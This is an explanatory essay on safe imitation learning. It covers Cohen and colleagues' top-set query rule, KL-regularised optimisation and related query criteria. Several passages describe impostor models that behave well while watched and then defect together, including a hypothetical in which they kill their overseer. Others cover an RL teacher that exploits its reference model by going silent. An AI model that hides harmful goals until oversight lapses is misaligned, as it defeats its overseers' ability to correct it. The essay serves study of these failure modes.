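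If the prior weight halves with each additional bit of program length, the designers have to guess how long a program must be to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. For a 20-bit program, $w$ is roughly one in a million, and each further bit halves both $w$ and the α that goes with it. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and there is no clear criterion for choosing one. A realistic model of a person would be far longer than 20 bits. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put $w$ at probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, and a suitable α for that value would begin with about 30 trillion zeros when written as a decimal.

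Guessing $w$ too high is much worse than guessing it too low. Suppose the designers estimate $w$ at one in a million and set α to 10⁻⁸. If $w$ is really one in a billion, α is ten times too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. If $w$ is really one in a thousand, the failure chance is at most 1 in 100,000, and the only downside is some unnecessary queries. Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, pointed out in the discussion that setting α at least requires only a guess at $w$, and not an estimate of how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each of countless possible traps.

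### Raising the weight by asking constantly at first

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to increase $w$ before the imitator starts acting on its own. The imitator queries the demonstrator at each of the first $N$ steps, and the posterior weights after those steps become the new prior. The demonstrator chooses every action during this period, so the imitator can do no harm, but it also saves the demonstrator no work.

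This helps a great deal if many candidates are wrong early. Suppose $w$ is one in a million and each answer contradicts half of the remaining wrong candidates by weight. After ten answers, the true policy has about a thousandth of the weight, so an α of 10⁻⁵ is enough for a 1% chance of failure. After twenty answers, it has about half the weight.

It hardly helps if each wrong candidate errs only once, at a different time from the others, as in the earlier example with 100 candidates. With a million candidates, a thousand queries in a row remove a thousand of them and raise $w$ only from 0.000001 to 0.000001001. The designers still need an α of about 10⁻⁸ after the demonstrator has answered a thousand questions.

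Randomness in the demonstrator's behavior also slows the process down. If the demonstrator picks A 60% of the time and a rival model gives A a probability of 50%, it takes about 34 answers on average to double the odds of the correct model against the rival.

Cohen argued under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that learning would at least begin with the favorable case. If the models first had to predict a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of those that start with more weight than the true model to get it wrong. The models that remained after this phase would be impostors, which can predict correctly but make a harmful prediction at some chosen moment. From then on, $w$ would be roughly the weight of the true model divided by the weight of the impostors.

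Christiano was less hopeful about that ratio. If the models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the true one took 100 bits more to specify than an effective impostor. The ratio would then be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a 1% failure chance would require an α of about 8 × 10⁻³³. Asking more questions would not help until the impostors started making mistakes. Cohen guessed that the true model is the shorter program, since an impostor has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines. He argued that because humans are compressible, a program that generates a model of the person and then runs it could be shorter than the model itself. Both were relying on intuitions about programs that nobody has written, so a designer cannot get a usable number from their exchange.

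### Wrong models that all agree

Evan Hubinger raised a sharper worry about α, in which a group of impostors together outweigh the true policy. They match it perfectly until it drops out of the top set, then all make the same harmful prediction at once. The models in the top set agree, so the imitator doesn't ask. Cohen answered that "if alpha is low enough, this won't ever happen", and that if α is too high, it won't take very long to happen.

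The first half of that answer is Theorem 2. The second half follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weights of all candidates that make the same prediction by the same factor. As long as the impostors' predictions match the true policy's, their weights relative to it don't change. The danger in Hubinger's scenario therefore comes from an α that was too large for the prior to begin with, and it doesn't grow while the predictions match. With a small enough α, even an impostor with a million times the true policy's weight causes only one query, because the true policy is still in the top set when their predictions first differ.

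Koen Holtman, another commenter, worked out what happens with a large α. In his example, a human works alone with the imitator and keeps a hammer to smash it if it misbehaves. The model class has 10¹⁰ equally weighted candidates. All but the true one pursue their own goals and foresee the hammer, so they predict exactly what the human expects until a moment when the human is distracted. Then they all choose the action that kills the human.

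If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 of the 10¹⁰ candidates, and the true policy has a one in a million chance of being among them, so the imitator almost certainly carries out the killing without asking. If α is 10⁻¹¹, the top set holds every candidate, including the true policy, which gives the fatal action a probability of 0. The imitator therefore asks, and the human's answer rules out all the impostors at once.

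Holtman used this example against Cohen's repeated claim that wrong models are no problem because "when they're wrong they'll get removed from the posterior". With the larger α, they are removed too late. Once the human is dead, the candidates disagree about what to do next and the imitator starts to query, but it gets only inaction in reply. Eventually it keeps only candidates that predict inaction forever. Holtman remarked that the best explanation of this evidence is that the demonstrator meant to be killed all along.

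Holtman's condition is correct and doesn't contradict the theorem. With a $w$ of 10⁻¹⁰ and an α of 10⁻⁴, α/w is a million, so Theorem 2 offers no protection. Cohen's claim holds as long as the true policy is in the top set. Holtman accepted that the method works in his example when α is below one divided by the number of candidates. He also noticed that much depends on the form of the top-set rule. Cohen and Hutter's earlier rule keeps models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior. If that share were 95%, the rule would leave out the true policy one time in twenty in this example.

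Holtman expected designers to want a larger α so that the system learns faster. They would then need a prior that gives the true model more weight than the impostors, and he doubted that a prior based on program length would do this, since many goals are simpler to write down than a human's. Operators may also want a larger α after deployment. Cohen listed what an impostor could still achieve against a low α, and one of the few possibilities was that the operators would quietly raise it after a billionth query.

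### Acting on a clear majority

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, sketched a rule for deterministic humans in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The rule lets the imitator overrule a minority of its candidates. It covers two actions, 0 and 1, and the designers choose two numbers. The first, δ, is a weight that the true policy is sure to reach, and the imitator starts by discarding every candidate whose weight is below δ. The second, ε, is an upper limit on the total weight of all harmful candidates.

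Let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of the surviving candidates that predict 0, and $p_1$ the total for those that predict 1. The imitator takes action 0 if $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$, or if no surviving candidate predicts 1. It takes action 1 under the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped, and asks otherwise. Cohen explained that harmful candidates can't control the result because together they contribute at most ε to the lead, so an action that leads by more than ε would still lead without them.

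This can save many queries. At first, each query removes about half of the surviving weight, so this stage takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. Afterwards, each query removes at least one candidate of weight δ or more, which adds at most about ε/δ queries. If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a million, the total is at most about 1,010 queries. The top-set rule could need nearly a million in the worst case, where a million equally weighted candidates each err where no other does.

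The margin rule gives less protection against wrong predictions from harmless candidates. Suppose ε is 0.05, candidates with a weight of 0.6 predict that person D goes left, and candidates with a weight of 0.4 predict right. The margin rule sends the truck left. Under the top-set rule with an α of 0.01, the imitator would ask, provided at least one candidate on each side is in the top set. If D always goes right because the left road has the weak bridge, the margin rule causes the accident. Kosoy's argument excludes this case by assuming that an imitator is safe whenever it relies only on harmless candidates, an assumption Kosoy wanted to justify formally. Earlier in the thread, Kosoy had called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless candidate.

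Under this rule, the designers still have to estimate $w$, since δ has to lie below it, and they now have to estimate ε as well. Kosoy conceded that neither is easy to determine but expected any safe method to have parameters of this kind. Christiano agreed that the rule settles the number of queries for deterministic humans. His main concern was again the ratio of harmful weight to true weight, ε/δ, which he thought could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy accepted this and sketched a new prior meant to reduce the ratio. Christiano found that approach frightening, because a harmful candidate might be able to exploit any flaw left in the prior.

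For humans who act partly by chance, Christiano expected the number of queries to grow with the square of ε/δ, since a harmful candidate could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. In the example above, 1,000 queries would become a million. The rule would also have to change, because an imitator that only compared the forecast probabilities of the two actions would never stop asking about a coin toss. Person R's left and right would tie at 1/2 every morning, so the lead would never exceed ε.

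## What goes wrong when ignorance is treated as the human's randomness

The simplest Bayesian imitator never asks. It has the same candidates and weights as the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, but it draws its own action from the weighted average of their predictions:

$$\xi(a) \;=\; \sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,\pi(a)$$

Here $w_\pi$ is the posterior weight of candidate π, and $\xi(a)$ is the probability that the imitator takes action $a$. The average is a sound forecast, but an imitator that samples from it reproduces its own uncertainty as if it were randomness in the demonstrator's behavior.

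### A 1% doubt becomes a 1% habit

Suppose person D never takes the road over the weak bridge, and the imitator is 99% sure of this. The remaining 1% of the weight belongs to a candidate that takes the bridge every day. Averaging the candidates gives the bridge a probability of 1%, so the imitator drives over it about one morning in a hundred. If its weights change only when D answers a query, that 1% never shrinks. The chance of at least one crossing is 63% in 100 mornings (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% in 300.

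One candidate never crosses the bridge and the other always does. The imitator therefore assigns zero probability to D being someone who crosses once in a while, yet it crosses once in a while itself.

The imitator could instead count its own choices as evidence, as if D had made them. A language model does something similar when it continues a text that it has partly written. On the first morning, the imitator avoids the bridge with probability 99%, which rules out "always the bridge", and it never crosses. With probability 1% it crosses, which rules out "never the bridge". The chance of ever crossing falls from 63% to 1%, but if the imitator does cross once, it crosses every day afterwards, certain that D would too.

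With an α of 0.01, the minimum rule would instead have asked D on the first morning.

### How an optimizer exploits the doubt

The damage can be much greater if another system has a reason to look for these leftover probabilities. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system (here called the optimizer) to earn reward, creates such a reason. The usual safeguard is the limit on how far the optimizer may stray from a reference model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described this in 2024 as the practice behind all the leading language models. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

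$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

This is the average evidence, in bits, that an observer would gather that π rather than ξ is choosing the actions. Over a longer run, $a$ is a whole sequence of actions.

If the reference were D himself, the penalty for crossing the bridge would be infinite, because D gives it a probability of 0. With the averaging imitator as the reference, the penalty for crossing with certainty is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the imitator also counts past actions as evidence, the optimizer incurs this penalty only once, because after the first crossing the reference assigns a probability of 1 to D always crossing.

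Training the imitator well does not close this gap. Training makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, only 0.0145 bits in this example, but the optimizer's safety depends on KL(optimizer ‖ demonstrator). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that this can be infinite even if both the optimizer and the demonstrator are very close to the imitator. For example, an optimizer that copies the 1% imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

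### Theorem 1 and the first snow

Theorem 1 shows that the leftover probabilities can remain large enough to matter in new situations, even after the imitator has seen a lot of data. The theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable policy and halves a policy's prior weight for each additional bit of program length. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical model of prediction that nobody can run exactly.

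Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $x$. Let $U$ be the reward function, $h$ the history so far, and $E$ an event that has never happened before. Once $E$ happens, for any reward target $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy π whose expected reward exceeds $v$ and for which

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;\le\; c + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))$$

The constant $c$ covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. This bound follows from the theorem's proof and is slightly tighter than the printed one. The last term is the hardest to interpret, though the freedom to choose $v$ can help make the product a simple number. The formula includes neither the length of the optimizer's future nor the amount of training data.

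The proof uses a modified version of any given candidate, which behaves like the original until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with a reward above $v$ and follows it. If the extra instructions add 20 bits to the program, the modified candidate starts with at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.

Until $E$ happens, the two candidates make identical predictions, so the ratio between their weights does not change. The same holds for every other candidate and its modified version. When $E$ happens, candidates with at least a millionth of the total weight therefore predict that the demonstrator will now start to maximize $U$. The average gives any sequence of actions at least a millionth of the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so that policy diverges from the average by at most 20 bits over the whole remaining run.

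Suppose it has never snowed on the delivery round. The policy "drive as D does until it snows, then take whichever road earns the most" fits every recorded morning as well as D's actual policy does. An imitator that only samples from its average would follow the first policy in about one in a million first snowfalls, but an optimizer with a budget of 20 bits can follow it every time. A thousand more mornings without snow would not change this, but a single query when it snows might.

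More training data does help in one way, because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. After many years of records, the first snow has already happened, so the next unprecedented event has to be more complicated. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their last month with that of their second month of life. But they also prove (Proposition 2) that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step number $T$ is always unprecedented, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. The optimizer can imitate the reference until the event occurs, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget.

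However, the proposition puts no limit on the wait, and what happens at step 10¹⁰⁰ doesn't matter to anyone. The practical concern is ordinary novelties like the snow. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Theorem 1 also doesn't establish whether the high-reward policy does any harm, which depends on a separate argument that a sufficiently clever system could earn the most reward by seizing control of how its reward is determined. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find the policy, either. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models learned to open chests, usually with a key but sometimes with a hammer after the key had failed. Before reinforcement learning, models with enough exposure matched the mix of options in their training data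 to within two percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning then turned this mix into firm decisions. In one setting, when 1 in 23 decisions in the data showed the switch to the hammer, nine of ten runs learned to switch. When the switch was too rare, training strengthened the familiar habit instead. An ideal optimizer could therefore find a behavior with a weight of one in a million, but a system that learns by trial and error might never try it.

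Limiting total variation distance instead would not solve the problem. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Theorem 2 shows that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. With a limit of 1%, the optimizer could cross the bridge almost one time in a hundred, even though D never does. A KL limit measured from D himself would rule this out.

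### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this argument in their experiment with a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's reference model. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

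Developers usually apply a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues could not get this to work. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. They instead built a network whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget, and gradually raised that budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because its teacher had learned to get much less reward than the others.

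Silence earned a steady 0.5 per reply, and the teachers drifted towards it in the pattern the proof describes. The 20-nat teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns on saying nothing, and staying silent after that used almost no more. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. The 10-nat teacher's budget was too small to change the spacing or make silence certain, but it still used almost all of that budget on moving towards silence.

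They then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same. The teacher produced empty turns about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. A limit per token that looks strict can therefore still allow a complete change of behavior.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

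| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 10-nat teacher | original, 84.7% | original, 71.0% |
| Original model and 20-nat teacher | original, 88.7% | original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between about 2 and 5 percentage points. In the comparison, the teacher became worse and simpler as its budget grew, but almost any account of excessive optimization would predict that. The better evidence for this account is that most of the teachers' losses came at the start.

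Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that an imitator has to give some credence to things the demonstrator would never do, that an optimizer can amplify that credence, that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple, and that an imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior. They consider the experiment good evidence for all but the third of these claims. Silence probably does earn the most reward here, but that isn't why it is simple.

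There are other gaps between the theorem and the test. Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian, and the teacher switched at the start of the conversation without waiting for an unprecedented event. After a few silent turns, Mixtral was likely to continue the silence, as a Bayesian imitator would be, but so would a model that merely tends to repeat patterns. Nobody counted silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, so the claim that the teacher's behavior differed more from real teachers' than from Mixtral's relies on a judgment that real teachers rarely behave this way. The experiment makes the theory plausible for real systems but does not confirm it.

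### Using the minimum as the reference

The proposed remedy is to use the minimum over the top set, $m(a)$, as the reference in place of the average. Theorem 4 states that any policy within a given KL budget of this pessimistic reference is also within the same budget of the demonstrator, provided the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set. The proof takes one line. If $d(a)$ is the demonstrator's probability, then $m(a) \le d(a)$, so

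$$\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{m(a)} \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{d(a)} \quad\text{for every } a, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,d)$$

In the snow example, the modified candidate still has a millionth of the weight, but this no longer helps the optimizer. The true policy gives crossing the bridge a probability of 0, so the minimum is 0 and no finite budget is enough to cross it.

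The reference can penalize even perfect imitation. Suppose the demonstrator chooses A two times in three, and the top set contains one candidate that gives A a probability of 1/3 and another that gives it 2/3. The minimum probability is then 1/3 for both A and B. An optimizer that copied the demonstrator exactly would incur a penalty of 0.67 bits per step and use up a 20-bit budget in 30 steps. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore allow the optimizer to decline to act, and ideally to ask the demonstrator. If it chooses A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/3 and asks otherwise, the penalty is zero.

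The guarantee is strongest for things the demonstrator never does. If D would cross the bridge on one morning in a thousand, crossing for certain on one morning uses about 10 bits, even when measured from D himself, so a 20-bit budget allows it. A designer who also wants to exclude rare mistakes has to keep the budget small.

Besides the difficulty of computing the reference, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that the optimizer sometimes has to ask for help and that staying close to human behavior limits what it can achieve. They promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what they could not do themselves. The commenter argued that people can judge results such as a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps. Another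 replied that rewards do not extend reliably to new situations either. The first commenter has a point about usefulness, but an imitator also has the least evidence about whether the human would object to an unfamiliar step, even one towards a good result.

### Attempts at something workable

Several groups have since studied methods related to the pessimistic reference, though none has built the reference itself for a language model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same top set in a guardrail, which rejects an action if any theory in the set gives it too high a probability of harm. The paper tests the guardrail on a simulated ten-lever machine that explodes if the reward from a pull is too large. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, but as α approached 1 it rejected little and the agent often died.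 For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

That result is discouraging for the top set, because its guarantee requires a small α. The machine had 1,024 equally likely reward rules, so limiting the chance of losing the true one to 1% requires an α of about 10⁻⁵. But the agent could not ask anyone for help, and an episode ended when the guardrail rejected every lever. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a human mentor to reduce the overcaution. They also warn that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

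The closest workable method is in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). The algorithm draws an output from one of several models, chosen at random, and computes that output's probability under each model. In the strictest version, it accepts the output with a probability equal to the lowest of these probabilities divided by their average. It therefore returns each output with exactly its lowest probability across the models, and abstains the rest of the time. This is the minimum rule, except that the algorithm abstains instead of querying, learns nothing when it abstains, and uses a fixed group of models without posterior weights.

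A looser version averages the lowest $s$ probabilities and makes up to $R$ attempts. Its risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. In a test with 30 image prompts, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a sanity check, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random returned such a picture a third of the time. With $s = 2$, the algorithm never returned one, but it abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. The source that hid the number was easy to detect because it assigned its own picture a probability of 1 and everything else 0.

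Their main obstacle is that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains. They expect more overlap between models when there are only a few possible answers, which is closer to an imitator's situation at a fork.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) treats the abstentions as a defect and removes them by having its algorithm pick one of the rejected outputs when every attempt fails. Its safety proof assumes that this will almost never happen. But if the models overlap by only 1%, ten attempts all fail 90% of the time, so the fallback produces most of the outputs. A system with a human on call should ask the human when its attempts fail.

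Other researchers apply pessimism to the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reviews methods that train several reward models and use the more pessimistic estimates, which reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves in a simplified setting that pessimism also helps when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Pessimism makes an optimizer less likely to do strange things, but an imitator can't learn from it what the human would do.

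*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor when its situation is too far from anything it has seen, without using a posterior. The agent assumes that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of queries both grow more slowly than time, even where some mistakes are irreversible. Such an agent would ask on the first snowy morning, provided its measure of distance takes snow into account. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation increases. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which for ten dimensions is $T^{21/22}$, almost as fast as $T$.

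## Measuring how much an answer would teach: mutual information

The top-set rule depends on the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives to each action. Mutual information uses every candidate, weighted by its posterior probability. It is the average number of bits that the demonstrator's next action would reveal about which candidate is true. This is high for person D, whose answer would identify the true candidate, and zero for person R, whose answer would reveal nothing about it.

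### Splitting the entropy in two

Let $w_\pi$ be the posterior weight of candidate π and $\xi(a)$ the weighted average forecast for action $a$. If the demonstrator chooses $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of π by $\pi(a)/\xi(a)$. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the evidence, in bits, that the choice provides for π. Mutual information is the average of this evidence over all candidates and actions:

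$$I \;=\; \sum_\pi w_\pi \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence of the candidate's forecast from the average forecast. It is never negative, so $I$ is 0 only if all candidates with nonzero weight make the same forecast.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the formula splits into two sums. The part with $\log_2 \pi(a)$ is minus the weighted average of the candidates' own entropies. In the other part, the weighted probabilities of each action add up to $\xi(a)$, which leaves the entropy of the forecast. Rearranged, this gives

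$$\underbrace{H(\xi)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_\pi w_\pi H(\pi)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The middle term, the expected conditional entropy, is the average randomness that remains once the true candidate is known. The split is 1 = 1 + 0 for person R and 1 = 0 + 1 for person D.

The formula also applies to the earlier mixed case, in which the imitator gives "always left", "always right" and "fair coin" a weight of 1/3 each. The forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and the candidates' entropies (0, 0 and 1) average 1/3, so the mutual information is 2/3 of a bit. An answer reduces doubt about the candidates, measured by the entropy of their weights, by the same amount. Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.585 bits. Either answer rules out one candidate and leaves weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which have an entropy of 0.918 bits, a drop of 0.667.

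In the earlier example with A and B, the entropy of the forecast was 0.92 bits both at the start and after 30 answers. The mutual information fell from 0.31 to 0.0003 bits over those answers, so a learner that used it as the trigger would stop asking, as it would under the top-set rule.

### From experiments to committees

The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced the measure in 1956 to compare experiments by the information they provide, where the purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, call it Lindley's measure and describe it as widely used in designing experiments and choosing priors. David MacKay brought the idea to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), which derives three criteria for choosing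 data, depending on what the learner is meant to gain information about.

In the same year, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed, in *Query by Committee*, a way to find informative questions without calculating the information directly. The learner picks several rules at random from those that fit all the answers so far, then looks for a question on which half of this committee says yes and half says no. With a large committee, the answer eliminates half of the remaining rules and so provides 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can. If the task is to find a hidden number between 0 and 1, each such answer gives one more binary digit of the number. Random questions provide less and less information, because more and more of them fall outside the interval that can still contain the number.

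In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analyzed a two-member committee that asks a question whenever its members disagree. They proved that, for some kinds of rules, the learner's errors fall exponentially with the number of questions. They also found that information gain can be a poor guide if the learner constructs its own questions. Suppose a driver takes the left road with light loads and the right road with heavy ones, and switches at a different weight for each of two trucks. A learner that asks only about the first truck can halve the range of possible switching weights for that truck with each question, gaining a full bit from every answer, but its errors about the second truck never decrease. An imitator that can ask only about the decision it currently faces avoids this problem, because both trucks come up in its work.

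Both committee papers assume that the same question always gets the same answer. Counting votes is unreliable when the demonstrator acts partly by chance. If one candidate gives left a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, their votes split evenly, which looks like the greatest possible disagreement. But the mutual information is only 0.0003 bits, and the top-set rule asks with probability 0.02.

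Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, pointed out this weakness and replaced the votes with mutual information in a method called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It selects questions where the average forecast is uncertain but the individual candidates are confident. Their main advance was to make this practical. Earlier methods calculated how much each possible answer would reduce the entropy of the model's parameters, so comparing 1,000 yes-or-no questions required 2,000 posterior updates. The split above needs only the current posterior and the entropies of the predicted answers.

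Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on artificial data with a block of noisy examples at the boundary between two classes. Choosing questions by total entropy did poorly there, because total entropy includes noise that the model already accounts for. On many of the real datasets, total entropy did as well as BALD, and they took this as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. In imitation learning, BALD's advantage therefore depends on how much the demonstrator's behavior varies by chance.

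Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied the split to neural networks that can represent complicated noise. They chose data either by mutual information or by total entropy, and compared the resulting predictions after 150 rounds. Mutual information gave better predictions where the amount of noise varied between inputs (an average log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better) and in a simulated control problem (1.18 against 0.57). The scores were almost equal (−2.04 and −2.06) on a task where outcomes followed one of two curves at random, because total entropy happened to be highest where data was scarce, so both methods favored the same data.

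### Variance and pairwise disagreement

Depeweg and colleagues also give a version that uses variance in place of entropy. With two actions, let $p_\pi$ be the probability that candidate π gives to A, and $\bar p$ the weighted average of these probabilities. Then

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) \;=\; \sum_\pi w_\pi\, p_\pi(1-p_\pi) \;+\; \sum_\pi w_\pi\,(p_\pi-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total variance of a choice scored 1 for A and 0 for B. The first term on the right is the average variance within the candidates. The second is the variance between them and measures epistemic uncertainty.

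Jain and Bates (2025) show in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that once a learner has a lot of data, mutual information is approximately the variance between candidates divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability and the result is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The same variance therefore means more mutual information when the outcome is nearly certain. If the imitator considers every probability of A between 0 and 1, the variance between candidates after $n$ answers is about $p(1-p)/n$. The true probability then cancels out, and the mutual information is about $0.72/n$ bits. An imitator that asks until the mutual information falls below 0.01 bits will therefore ask about 72 times, whether the person chooses A half the time or nine times in ten.

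A further option is to compare the candidates directly with one another. Gillis and Trappenberg contrast such pairwise measures with the entropy split. The average pairwise KL divergence is

$$\sum_\pi\sum_\rho w_\pi\, w_\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

It is never smaller than mutual information. It becomes infinite if any candidate gives zero probability to an action that another gives a positive probability, however little weight the two candidates have. A designer who used it as a trigger would still need a cutoff like α to decide which candidates to consider.

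### Four cases beside the top-set rule

The table compares these measures for pairs of candidates. In the first three rows, each candidate has a weight of 1/2. In the last row, one candidate has 99% of the weight and gives A a probability of 1, while the other has 1% of the weight and gives B a probability of 1. The query probabilities use an α of 0.005.

| Probability of A under the two candidates | Total entropy | Average entropy of the candidates | Mutual information | Variance between candidates | Average pairwise KL | Top-set query probability |
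|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | infinite | 1 |
| 70% and 30% | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.04 | 0.244 | 0.4 |
| 100% (weight 99%) and 0% (weight 1%) | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.0099 | infinite | 1 |

In the first two rows, mutual information and the top-set rule agree completely. In the third, the mutual information is small because a single answer gives little evidence about which candidate is true. An answer of A multiplies the odds of the first candidate against the second by only 7/3. The top-set rule depends instead on how much the candidates disagree. The lowest probability either candidate assigns to each action is 30%, so the imitator can act alone 60% of the time. It needs about 17 answers on average before one candidate drops out.

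The criteria give different results in the last row. Suppose A is the left road and B the right one, and the imitator is 99% sure that person D always goes left. The answer "left" would provide 0.0145 bits and "right" would provide 6.64 bits, but the imitator gives "right" a probability of only 1%. The average is 0.081 bits, which is less than in the third row. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the imitator would ask about the 70/30 demonstrator and drive left without asking D.

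If D in fact always goes right because the left road has the weak bridge, the imitator will drive over the bridge every morning and never discover its mistake. An imitator using the top-set rule asks on the first morning, and that one answer permanently settles which road D takes. This protection depends on α, because with an α of 0.02 the dissenting candidate would not be in the top set, and this imitator would take the bridge too.

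Lowering the threshold on mutual information doesn't combine the advantages of both rules, because it also makes the imitator ask about differences that hardly matter. To catch a dissenter with a weight of one in a million, which an α of 10⁻⁷ keeps in the top set, the threshold would have to be about 0.00002 bits. Two equally weighted candidates that give A probabilities of 50.3% and 49.7% exceed that threshold, so the imitator would ask at every step for thousands of steps. The top-set rule would ask at about one step in 170.

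Mutual information suits a learner that must learn as much as possible about a person's habits from a limited number of questions. That learner should prefer the 70/30 question, because the answer to the other one will almost certainly match what it already predicts. The top-set rule suits an imitator for which one wrong action could be disastrous. It asks many questions with unsurprising answers in order to have a guarantee about the rare surprising ones. Some designs use information gain to set the query probability itself, so they too can overlook confident minorities unless they add a separate safeguard.

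### Does it measure ignorance or conflict?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information lacks several properties a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. Their main example is a learner that knows nothing about how often a person chooses A, so it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. They expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum here, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of uncertainty count as aleatoric. For a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to "always A" and "always B", both equally likely, mutual information is a full bit, even though this learner knows more. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

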